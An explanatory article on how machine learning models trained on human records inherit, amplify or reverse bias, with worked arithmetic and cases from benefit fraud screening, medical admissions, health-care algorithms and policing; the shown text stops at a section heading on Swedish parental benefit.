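# Bias in machine learning trained on human-produced data, and which errors do the most harm in public administration

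## How models learn from human records, and what bias, error and harm mean

Machine learning builds a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. Public authorities use it to decide, for instance, which benefit claims an official should check first. The examples nearly always come from people, and include caseworkers' decisions, inspectors' findings, reviewers' grades and ordinary writing. A model fitted to such records can reproduce, enlarge or even reverse the mistakes and prejudices in them. In a government office, some mistakes can cause a person to be accused of fraud or to lose money that the law entitles them to, while others leave a real problem unnoticed.

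Machine learning is still fairly new in public administration. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had deployed one machine learning model and was developing or testing four more. Other systems that score claimants use hand-written rules. They can harm people just as badly, but they provide no evidence about learning from data.

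### Learning from old claims

A benefits office might want to know which claims are wrong. Whether a given claim is wrong is the *target*, a fact about the world. Nobody can tell this from a form, so the office uses old claims that an official has already judged, and the official's recorded conclusion serves as the *label*. Each old claim also has *features*, the recorded facts that the model may use, such as household size or rent. The old claims, with their features and labels, make up the *training data*, and learning from such labelled examples is called supervised learning.

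Deciding what a model should predict also requires judgment. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), from the UK Department for Work and Pensions, excludes from its headline figure overpayments of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, that claimants could not reasonably have known to report. These came to 3.6% of spending on the benefit, compared with 2.3% for the overpayments that the department did count. A model built to find "wrong claims" would learn different things depending on whether the excluded cases were labelled as wrong.

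Fitting works by trial and correction. The learning algorithm starts with a formula $f$ full of adjustable numbers, computes a score for every old claim, compares the scores with the labels, and changes the numbers so as to shrink the average gap:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the features of claim $i$, $y_i$ for its label (1 for wrong, 0 for correct), and $\ell$ for a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The expression does not include the target, so a model that fits the labels perfectly reproduces the officials' conclusions, even where those conclusions differ from the truth.

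The fitted model then gives each new claim a score. The office has to pick a *threshold* for these scores, because training does not set one. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) defines the decision $D$ as 1 if the predicted score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. A lower threshold catches more wrong claims but also flags more correct ones.

Developers hold back part of the data to test the model. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe a lender with 1,000 past cases who trains on 600, uses 100 to compare versions and keeps 300 for the final test. But the test cases have the same kind of label as the training cases, so a good result in the benefits office would show only that the model agrees with the officials, who may be wrong.

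Amsterdam built a similar system for welfare applications. The city lists it in the Dutch register of public algorithms as "Smart Check", which was trained on historical data and used 15 data points per application. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the label was "investigation-worthy", and an application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. It had also drawn its training cases from past investigations, so more than half of them were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

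### Four kinds of record

"Human-produced data" covers at least four things, and each goes wrong in its own way.

The simplest training labels are recorded decisions, such as whether an application was granted or refused, or whether a case was investigated or let through. These labels record what an official did. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect one group than another on the same facts, the model learns that pattern too.

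Records of what officials discovered, such as overpayments or arrests, depend on where officials looked, although they seem more reliable because they describe something that did happen. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a factory owner who counts errors at several sites and monitors one more closely. That site will show more errors even if its workers are no more careless.

Annotations and ratings are judgements that people make to produce data, or that developers later use as data, such as a manager's score for a job candidate. Errors in them often arise because the rater lacks relevant knowledge. Suresh and Guttag cite a project on the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which annotators from the community recognised phrases that seemed aggressive as lyrics by a local rapper. A general-purpose tool would have classified them as threats.

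Ordinary prose needs no annotator, because a language model learns to predict the next word of a text and the text itself provides the labels. The text also passes on the associations of the people who wrote it. Garg and colleagues showed this in 2018 with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. Embeddings trained on the text of a given decade reflected that decade's stereotypes about women and ethnic minorities.

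### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" causes confusion because people use it for at least three different ideas. Birhane (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias*, reflects this usage by applying the term to "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" performance or outcomes. A system can have one of these problems without having the others.

One meaning of bias is systematic statistical error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, contrasts this with random error, which may distort a single result but balances out on average. For example, a model might overestimate the processing time of every claim by two days. The model is statistically biased, but if managers use its forecasts only to plan shifts, no group does worse than another and nobody has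 a grievance.

Bias can also mean a difference in outcomes between groups. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, recalls supervising a university mathematics exam for which students were assigned to halls in alphabetical order. The last hall held about 80 students whose surnames began with Z, and all but one of them were Asian. The rule sorted people almost perfectly by ethnicity. There was no statistical error because the rule involved no estimate, and there was no unfairness because the hall had the same desks and lighting as the others.

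Then there is unfair treatment. Suppose an office stops payments on the strength of a score, gives no reasons and hears no reply. Suppose too that the scores lean in no direction and that the stops fall evenly on every group. Many people would still call this unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* classes such complaints as non-comparative: the claimant objects that the authority owed her something better, whatever it did to anyone else. (Some scholars would file this under justice and keep "fairness" for comparisons.)

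In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) argue that all three involve systematic deviation from some norm. The claim that a model is biased is therefore incomplete until someone names the norm. They add that the same code can be unbiased at one university and biased at another, because the population and the purpose differ.

People who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about bias, most sharply when accurate data describe an unjust world. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) argue in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that perfectly measured crime data would be free of statistical bias but not of normative bias, because crime rates themselves reflect social conditions, including how the law defines crime. Philosophers disagree about such cases. Hellman argues that an institution that acts on differences produced by past injustice compounds that injustice, and so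 has a moral reason to refrain, though other reasons can outweigh it. Eva starts from nearly the opposite intuition, that giving two groups the same scores when their risks really differ wrongs the safer group. More data will not resolve this disagreement, so passing a statistical audit does not settle whether an agency's system is fair.

### Bias, error and harm

Bias in any of these senses is a tendency, visible only across many cases. An *error* is a single wrong output, such as a correct claim that gets flagged. Even unbiased models make errors, and one claimant's file will rarely show whether her claim was wrongly flagged because of bias or by chance.

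*Harm* is what the error does to someone, and it depends heavily on what happens next. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Children at the end of the alphabet, whose surnames were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. Stinson compares this with the exam hall, where the same rule sorted people in much the same way but harmed no one. NIST's *AI Research* page notes that bias is "not always a negative phenomenon".

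Amsterdam offers a cleaner comparison because its system stayed roughly the same while the consequences of being flagged changed. When the city first ran its model on recent applications, experts re-examined the flagged ones only to measure accuracy, and a false flag had no effect on the applicant. In the 2023 live pilot, an investigator who received a flagged application could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home.

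Mitchell and colleagues point out that the usual measures of a model's performance count every error of a given type as equally bad for whoever suffers it. Refusing someone a loan for their education counts the same as refusing someone else a similar sum for a holiday home.

### Counting the errors

A positive result means that the model flagged the claim, which is bad for the claimant. A *false positive* is a correct claim that the model flags, and a *false negative* is a wrong claim that it doesn't flag. For example, an office might have 10,000 claims, of which 3% are wrong, and a model that flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones.

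| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 (true positives) | 970 (false positives) | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 (false negatives) | 8,730 (true negatives) | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of correct claims that the model flags, here 970 out of 9,700, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 240 out of 1,210, or about 20%. So roughly four in five flagged people did nothing wrong, even though the model clears nine in ten correct claims. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The model gets 89.7% of claims right, but an office that flagged nobody would get 97% right.

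The cause is the *base rate*, the true share of claims that are wrong. Write $b$ for the base rate, $c$ for the share of wrong claims caught and $r$ for the false positive rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c\,b}{c\,b + r\,(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. A base rate of 3% is realistic, since the Department for Work and Pensions estimates that 3 in 100 Personal Independence Payment claims were overpaid in the year to 2026, up from 1 in 100 the year before. For Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, the figure was 21 in 100. A model with the same 80% detection rate and 10% false positive rate would have a precision of 68% at the Universal Credit base rate, but under 8% at a base rate of 1 in 100. Whether a screening tool with these error rates is tolerable or wrong about nearly everyone it flags therefore depends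 on the base rate.

Precision in use can also be well below precision in a trial. In a pilot of a British tool for checking housing benefit, 64% of the claims flagged as high risk were wrong. Over the next three years of use, the figures were 37%, 34% and 37%, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The tool does not use machine learning, but the arithmetic is the same for any system that flags people. A lower base rate in the everyday caseload than in the pilot would be enough to cause such a drop, though other things could too.

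A model can seem biased against one group by its false positive rate, the share of innocent people it flags, and against another by the share of flagged people who are innocent. In tests of Amsterdam's original model, Lighthouse Reports found a false positive rate of 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. But among the people the model flagged, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly. Readers therefore need to know which rate a claim of bias refers to, and writers use the names differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged, which is one minus precision. In writing on loans, "positive" often means approval, so a wrongful refusal is a false negative.

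### Seven places where harm can start

Error rates describe a problem without locating its cause. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the gap with two imaginary colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women; she adds records of women who had heart attacks, and it improves. The other predicts the suitability of job applicants from human ratings and finds that the model marks women down. He adds more women too, and nothing changes, because the raters' judgements were the trouble and the new records contain more of the same. Their framework names seven sources, following the life of a system from data to use:

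- Historical bias: the data describe the world accurately, and the world they describe produces harmful results.
- Representation bias: the training data contain too few people of some kind, or come from a different place or period.
- Measurement bias: a feature or label is a poor proxy for the thing it stands for, or a poorer one for some groups, as arrests are for crime.
- Aggregation bias: one model covers groups for whom the same recorded fact means different things.
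- Learning bias: a technical choice widens the gaps, as when developers shrink a model to save space and it loses accuracy on rare cases.
- Evaluation bias: the test data do not resemble the people on whom the system will run.
- Deployment bias: people use the output for something other than its purpose, such as setting the length of a sentence with a tool built to predict reoffending.

The categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge, and they deliberately supply no checklist of remedies. A benefits office that trains a model on past investigations may have several of these problems at once. Its labels are officials' opinions, its cases are only those that somebody chose to check, and the poverty that shapes the features may have unjust causes. The framework offers no way to predict which problem will dominate, or even whether the model will be too harsh or too lenient on a particular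 group. It also does not rank problems by how much they harm people, so it lists an unrepresentative set of test photographs alongside a false record of fraud.

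## When the recorded answer is wrong

Label bias is the easiest of these problems to put into a formula, and the formula shows whether a model will be too harsh or too lenient on a group.

### The arithmetic of a wrong label

Suppose that a share $p$ of a group's claims really are wrong. Officials miss a share $b$ of those and record them as correct. They also record a share $a$ of the correct claims as wrong. The share of the group's claims that carry the label "wrong" is then

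$$\text{learned rate} = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

A model that fits the labels well learns this rate instead of $p$. Label bias arises when the gap between the two differs between groups, usually because officials make one kind of mistake more often about one group.

Suppose that 10% of claims are wrong in each of two groups, and that officials never accuse anyone wrongly ($a = 0$). They miss half of the wrong claims in the first group and a fifth in the second. The model learns rates of 5% and 8%, so it will rate the second group as 60% riskier than the first, although the true rates are the same.

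Even a low rate of wrongful accusations can distort the learned rate substantially, because correct claims usually far outnumber wrong ones. If officials also recorded 5% of the second group's correct claims as wrong, its learned rate would rise to 12.5%, above the true 10%. More than a third of the "wrong" labels would then belong to people who had done nothing wrong. The model overstates a group's rate whenever $(1-p)a$ is greater than $pb$. At a base rate of 10%, this happens when $a$ exceeds a ninth of $b$.

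The formula also applies to individual claims. If $p(x)$ is the true chance that a claim with features $x$ is wrong, and officials make mistakes at a constant rate within the group, the model's score is $a + (1-a-b)\,p(x)$. If $a+b$ is below 1, the scores are closer together than the true chances but in the same order. The model can therefore still rank claims correctly within each group, but it can misrank claims from different groups. In the example without wrongful accusations, a claim from the first group with a 30% chance of being wrong scores 15%, while a claim from the second group with a 20% chance scores 16%. An investigator working down the list would open the second claim first.

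### Why testing and deleting do not help

A test on held-back claims would not reveal the false gap, because the same officials labelled those claims too, and the model's 5% and 8% would match their labels. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, observe that developers benchmark most automated decision systems on predictive accuracy, and that nobody is accountable for whether the systems do any good once in use. To detect label bias, a tester needs other evidence about the target, such as a fresh check by people who don't know the original decision.

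Deleting the group variable removes the false gap completely only if none of the remaining features, alone or in combination, helps predict the group. Suppose the office deletes the variable but keeps postcodes, and that nine in ten claimants in one district belong to the first group, while nine in ten in another belong to the second. The learned rates for the two districts are then 5.3% and 7.7%, so four fifths of the false gap remains as a difference between districts.

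### Past decisions: St George's medical school

The most direct kind of wrong label is a past decision by someone who was prejudiced. The usual example is a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1980s. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes the school's old admission files as the program's training data, but strictly speaking the program was a set of hand-written rules. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules to imitate them, and adjusted the rules until the results matched their decisions. The case is still instructive because he did by hand roughly what a learning algorithm does automatically.

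Franglen finished the program in 1979. That year the school ran it alongside the human assessors, and it agreed with them 90 to 95% of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. In effect, this tested the program against its own labels, but the school took the result as proof that the program could replace the assessors. By 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who reported the program to the authorities with his colleague Aggrey Burke, came across it in 1986. In Collier (2020), *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, he recalls asking an administrator to change one applicant on the screen from a white man to a non-white woman, which raised the score from 19 to 37. High scores were bad, and the change was enough to turn an interview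 into a rejection. According to IEEE Spectrum, the official inquiry found that a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score and that being a woman added three on average, which together match the 18-point increase Collier saw.

As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants to St George's each year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race, according to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reflected the bias already present in staff decisions. They add that St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, so other schools may well have had worse prejudices that nobody had written down.

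A minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). The program contained explicit penalties, which helped the inquiry. A modern model may have millions of adjustable numbers, none of them labelled "surname". Anyone with access to such a model can still use Collier's test by changing one fact and comparing the scores. But the test will understate the bias if the model also infers group membership from other features that the tester leaves unchanged.

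### Convenient proxies: health costs and arrests

A label can be wrong even if nobody who made the records was prejudiced. Organisations often cannot observe what they want to know, so they use a number they already have instead.

American health systems buy software to find patients who would benefit from extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used product that predicted health care costs instead of medical need. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on White patients who are equally ill. Cost therefore reflects a smaller share of their medical need.

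The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients to whom the software had given the same risk score, and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A conventional test would have missed this because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, the software predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost itself would have passed the usual checks for a reliable, well-measured quantity. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had data on patients' health.

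The health case also shows that you cannot tell who an error harms just from whether the score is too high or too low. A score that is too low deprives a patient of care, but it spares a benefit claimant from investigation.

Many American courts use risk scores when deciding whom to release. Developers fit these scores to records of new arrests, as a proxy for new offences, because nobody has a record of who offended. But police fail to arrest many offenders, and they arrest some innocent people. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) collects evidence that such errors vary by race. In one set of figures, Black people made up 29% of drug arrests but only an estimated 12.5% of people who used illegal drugs. Taken at face value, these figures mean that police arrested Black users at nearly three times the rate of other users.

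Those figures are only a rough guide, since drug arrests can include sellers as well as users. They also don't show how large the bias is for violent crime, where police more often respond to a victim's report and have less choice about whom to pursue. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the bias extends to violent crime as well, but arrest records alone cannot establish whether it does.

When a label is biased, extra information can make a model worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of people who live under different levels of policing. If two defendants have the same number of past arrests, and one comes from a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that defendant is more likely to be arrested again. But he is probably less likely to commit another crime, because it takes less offending to collect the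 same number of arrests where there are more police. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest, the label, but worsens its predictions of crime, the target. A developer who chose features by testing them against arrest records would keep the neighbourhood in the model.

### Annotators: describing facts and judging people

An organisation without usable records can pay people to label examples. The labels then depend on how the organisation words the question, as Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed in *Judging facts, judging norms*.

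The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for apartment buildings and a set of rules for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people labelled each one under each of two sets of instructions. Under the first set, people did not see the rule and said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Under the second, people read the rule and said whether the picture or comment broke it.

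The answers from people who only described facts yielded more violations under all four codes, although both methods should logically give the same result. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. For 38% of the meals, the difference between the two sets of answers was statistically significant.

The if-then rule cannot fully explain the gap. Although a single mistaken "yes" out of three is enough to create a violation, people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they had not seen a rule. A lack of context doesn't fully explain it either, because a gap remained in another version where the researchers told the describers, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who are judging give close cases the benefit of the doubt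 because a wrong judgement could hurt someone, whereas a wrong description is merely inaccurate.

Models trained on the descriptions reproduced the harshness. Tested against people's direct judgements, they were less accurate than models trained on such judgements and had higher false positive rates under every code. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, better labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while a larger model raised it by 2.1%, though those results varied a good deal between training runs.

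The annotators were online workers applying made-up rules, so the size of the gap can't be assumed to hold in a benefits office, but its direction is still a warning. After a case like St George's, a department might avoid its caseworkers' opinions by training a model on bare facts, such as whether two adults receive post at an address, and using code to apply the rule about undeclared partners. The result could easily be harsher than the caseworkers' decisions, because it would leave out the allowances they make in doubtful cases. Balagopalan and colleagues do not say which method gives the correct answer when the facts are ambiguous, but they reject the idea that the factual method is neutral.

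### How thresholds enlarge a gap

In all these cases the model copies an error. The error can also grow when an office turns scores into decisions. As an extreme example, suppose that a model's only input is each claimant's group, and that it scores everyone in the first group at 5% and everyone in the second at 8%. A threshold of 6% flags everyone in the second group and nobody in the first.

Real scores are more spread out, and the effect then depends on where the threshold is. Suppose that the scores in both groups follow the same bell curve, except that biased labels have pushed one group's scores up by 0.3 standard deviations:

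| Share flagged in the lower-scoring group | Share flagged in the higher-scoring group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 8.9% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.1 |

The labels are equally biased in all three rows. A fraud team that can investigate only a few claims will be in a situation like those near the bottom of the table, where the ratio between the groups is largest. The gap in percentage points shrinks down the table, from 12 points to about 1, so whether a threshold "amplifies" bias depends partly on how one measures it.

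*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2020) describes a more abrupt effect, using hiring as an example. Suppose two thirds of the promising applicants from a disadvantaged group would be good employees, but past managers recorded some of these good applicants as unsuitable. If the managers mislabelled more than a quarter of the good applicants, fewer than half of the promising applicants have a good label. A model trained to make as few errors as possible will then reject the entire group.

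*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao et al., 2017) reports the best-known early measurement of amplification, from a model trained to describe what people in photographs were doing. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but 84% in the model's predictions. When a picture of someone cooking is unclear, "woman" is more likely to be right, so a model that always picks the likelier answer will pick "woman" too often. This can happen even if every label is accurate.

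### Are models more biased than their data?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that amplification is the normal result of training on a biased outcome such as rearrest. They used data from COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants, where Black people had a high-risk label at 2.07 times the rate of everyone else. They then trained a logistic regression, a standard and fairly simple model, on those labels. It labeled Black people high-risk at 2.66 times the rate of everyone else.

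The increase is real, but it isn't evidence about rearrest. The label in this experiment was COMPAS's own score, divided into "high" and "low". The experiment therefore trained one model to imitate another, and its result cannot show whether COMPAS exaggerated the disparities in arrest records. The paper also reports that Black people received scores 12 to 19% higher than similar people of other races. According to the paper, this comparison accounts for criminal history, but none of the variables listed in its appendix measures it.

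The general claim also has a mathematical problem. If an ordinary logistic regression has race among its features, its average score for each racial group exactly equals that group's labelled rate in the training data, so the scores cannot exaggerate the average gap. Any extra disparity must come from the threshold and, as the bell-curve example shows, would change if the threshold moved. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai give a more relevant result from mortgage lending. Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2023) trained a model on lenders' actual decisions and found that racial bias grew by over 13%. The model was more biased than the lenders it learned from, although a threshold could explain this as well.

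Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that a model can get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime. They are replying to critics who say that forcing a model to treat racial groups more equally makes it less accurate, and so lets more dangerous people go free. Their reply follows directly from the difference between the label (arrests) and the target (crime), and it is a good one in principle.

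The article's numbers support it less well. They are also easy to misread, because the article first uses "false positive" for someone wrongly classed as high-risk, and later for a reoffender wrongly classed as low-risk. The figures here use the first meaning. Making the model flag Black people and others at nearly equal rates cut false positives among Black people from 63 to 2. But of the 262 Black people in the test whom the follow-up data recorded as reoffending, the model now flagged 12, down from 155. The rates became more equal because the model flagged hardly anyone, only 14 of 621 Black people and 9 of 623 others. For this change not to harm the public, almost none of the 143 additional missed cases could involve a serious offence, and the article doesn't show that.

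A milder constraint, which aimed to equalise error rates, gave a more favourable result. False positives among Black people fell from 96 to 27, while missed cases rose from 62 to 133. Total errors barely changed, from 158 to 160, so this fairer model was about as accurate as the original, even when measured against the biased label. Whether it was better depends on how one weighs jailing someone needlessly against releasing someone who reoffends.

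### Choosing a better label

If the label causes the bias, replacing it should help more than adjusting the finished model, as it did in the health care case. Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they developed a new label that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions. It reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

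Comparing labels does not have to take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for choosing the least biased label and tests it on total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. But even a better label can understate the needs of people with poor access to care. Doctors can diagnose a chronic condition only in patients they see, so these people will have too few diagnoses as well as too little spending.

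Sometimes there is no better label, as with reoffending. Blum and Stangl prove that a fairness constraint can make up for a biased label under certain conditions. In their hiring example, the developer requires the model to accept the same share of recorded good applicants from each group. Training under this constraint recovers the best possible model despite the wrong labels, because the managers in the example mislabel good applicants at random, so those still labeled good are a representative sample of all the good ones. Requiring the model to select equal shares of each group, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai did in their main test, works under a narrower range of conditions.

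The proof also assumes that good applicants are equally common in both groups and that the labels are not too noisy. Officials are unlikely to make mistakes at random, since they tend to suspect particular kinds of people within a group. An agency cannot use biased labels to check whether the two groups have the same base rate. It needs some cases that officials examined without first choosing whom to suspect.

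## When people or outcomes are missing from the data

A benefits office learns whether a claim is wrong only by checking it, and it can check only a few. The other claims have features but no labels. Statisticians call this *selective labels*, because somebody's choice determined which cases have a recorded outcome. A separate problem is that some people hardly appear in the records at all. One office might have files on thousands of young claimants and have checked none of them, while another has checked all its young claimants but has had only twelve. Neither office has enough checked claims from young people to train an accurate model for them. But missing outcomes tend to bias scores in a direction that depends on how officials chose whom to check, whereas having too few people mainly makes the scores unreliable.

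### How prejudiced searches can lower a group's score

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on the work of prejudiced officials can have the opposite bias if their prejudice affects only the choice of whom to check.

Their example is police officers who stop pedestrians and decide whom to search for contraband. An officer sees the facts that go into the record, such as the person's age and the time and place of the stop. The officer also sees things that nobody writes down, such as how the person behaves. The officer searches when

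$$\Pr(\text{contraband} \mid \text{everything the officer sees}) \;\ge\; c - \tau$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a search relative to the value of finding something, and $\tau$ is the officer's prejudice against a person, which is zero for anyone outside the disfavoured group. A prejudiced officer therefore searches members of that group on weaker grounds.

Suppose half of the people in the group look nervous when an officer stops them, and 35% of those carry contraband. The other half look calm, and 5% of them carry it, so the true rate for the whole group is 20%. The records don't show who looked nervous, so a model must give everyone in the group the same score. Let $c$ be 30%. Unbiased officers search only the nervous people and find contraband on 35% of them, so a model trained on the search results scores the whole group at 35%. Strongly biased officers, with a $\tau$ of at least 25 percentage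 points, search everyone and find contraband on 20%, so a model trained on their results scores the group at 20%.

More bias has produced a lower score, which is what Rambachan and Roth call *bias reversal*. Their proof rests on splitting the score into two parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true rate} + \text{average extra risk, from unrecorded cues, of those searched}$$

The second part is 15 points when officers are unbiased, because they search only people whose behaviour looks suspicious. It shrinks as prejudice leads officers to search people who look less suspicious, and reaches zero when they search everyone.

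The effect can be large. A second group that behaves exactly like the first, but faces no prejudice from the officers, would score 35%. If the police let the model decide and keep the 30% threshold, it will pick everyone in the second group and nobody in the first, although both carry contraband at the same rate.

### The same searches, three different models

Bias reversal depends on what the developer asks the model to predict. Two other choices lead back to the familiar result, in which prejudice makes the model harsher:

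| What the model predicts | Records used | Score with unbiased officers | Score with strongly biased officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband | Searched people | 35% | 20% |
| Whether officers search the person | Everyone stopped | 50% | 100% |
| Whether officers find contraband, counting the unsearched as innocent | Everyone stopped | 17.5% | 20% |

Rambachan and Roth prove a theorem for each row. As $\tau$ rises, the group's score in the first row never rises, and its scores in the other two rows never fall. The scores may also stay the same. If $\tau$ were only 20 points, officers in the example would search anyone with a 10% chance of carrying contraband. That would still be only the nervous people, so the table would not change.

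A harsher score can be more accurate. In the third row, the biased officers' records give the correct figure, 20%, because no outcomes are missing from them, while the unbiased officers' records make the group look safer than it is.

An agency could easily create the situation in the third row by accident. In a case-management database, an empty "fraud found" field may mean that an official checked the claim and found nothing, or that nobody checked it. A developer who reads every blank as "no fraud" labels every unchecked claimant as innocent. Rambachan and Roth note that this treatment of missing outcomes is common in certain medical applications, and that developers of hiring software often train on the human decision itself, as in the second row.

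### What bias reversal depends on

The theorem about search results applies only if officers act on something missing from the records. If the records included nervousness, the model would score nervous people at 35% whether or not the officers were prejudiced. There would be evidence about calm people only if prejudiced officers had searched some of them.

The reversal also depends on accurate outcomes. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers neither fabricate nor ignore evidence. If the biased officers in the example planted contraband on about 19% of the innocent people they searched, the group's score would rise back to 35% and the reversal would disappear. Planting evidence at that rate would be extreme in a street search, where an officer either finds contraband or doesn't. But a benefit investigation often ends in a judgement, such as whether two people live together as a couple, and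 an investigator who distrusts a group may decide doubtful cases against its members. This label bias can cancel the reversal, so the reversal is less safe to expect in benefit investigations than in street searches.

The result also depends on the form of the prejudice, which in the model only lowers the threshold for a search. Suppose instead that officers watch members of a distrusted group closely before choosing whom to search, but pick people from other groups more or less at random, so that searches find contraband 35% of the time in the distrusted group and 20% of the time in the others. The distrusted group then gets the higher score. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group than another, may lead to different conclusions. Random mistakes by officers don't overturn the theorem, provided that they are unrelated to the person's actual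 risk and follow a suitable distribution.

The model must also have data on group membership, or other features that reveal it. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the developer deletes the group variable, leaving nothing that could replace it. The model then pools all the searches and scores everyone at 25%. Scores rise from 20% for the people whom officers treated unfairly and fall from 35% for the others. Deleting the variable, which many people regard as the cautious choice, removes an advantage that the mistreated group would otherwise have had.

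The same logic applies when officials see outcomes only for people they approve. If a prejudiced manager hires only the strongest applicants from a disfavoured group, those recruits will do well, and a model trained on their performance will overrate later applicants from the group. Officials' leniency can also count against the people they favour. If a fraud team checks war veterans only when the evidence against them is overwhelming, nearly all of those checks will find fraud, and a model trained on them will rate veterans as high risk.

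The resulting model can still be unfair. The theorem only compares it with the model that less prejudiced officers would have produced, so a group's score can be too high. In the example, unbiased officers gave the group a score 15 points above its true rate.

### Evidence from police records

Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on New York's stop-and-frisk programme, using records from 2008 to 2013 that cover over 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches. They kept only the searches of Black people and non-Hispanic white people. The forms include the officer's reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", and they left this reason out of their final models so that it could stand in for the unrecorded cue.

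The researchers could not vary the prejudice of real officers, so they simulated it by deleting searches. They used half of the data to estimate each person's risk, with the officer's reason included. In the other half, they treated people below a risk cut-off as if they had never been searched, and they lowered the cut-off for Black people to simulate more prejudice. They always kept half of the searches, but the Black share of those searches varied from 80% to 95%. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained on what the searches found put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels put more there.

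The features and outcomes in this test were real, but the prejudice was artificial and followed the theory's threshold rule exactly. The test shows that the effect still appears in messy data with an ordinary statistical model. It can't show that New York's officers decided whom to search this way.

*Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Riksrevisionen, the Swedish national audit office, cites a study of people whom the police suspected of drug offences. About 30% of cases ended with a finding that no crime had occurred when the suspect's mother was born in Africa or south-west Asia, compared with about 15% when she was born in the Nordic countries. A lower threshold for suspecting the first group would produce such a gap, although other differences between the cases could contribute. A model trained on how these cases ended would tend to learn that suspicions about this group are less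 often justified, while one trained on whom the police suspected would reproduce the officers' suspicions.

### What random checks reveal: Sweden's parental benefit

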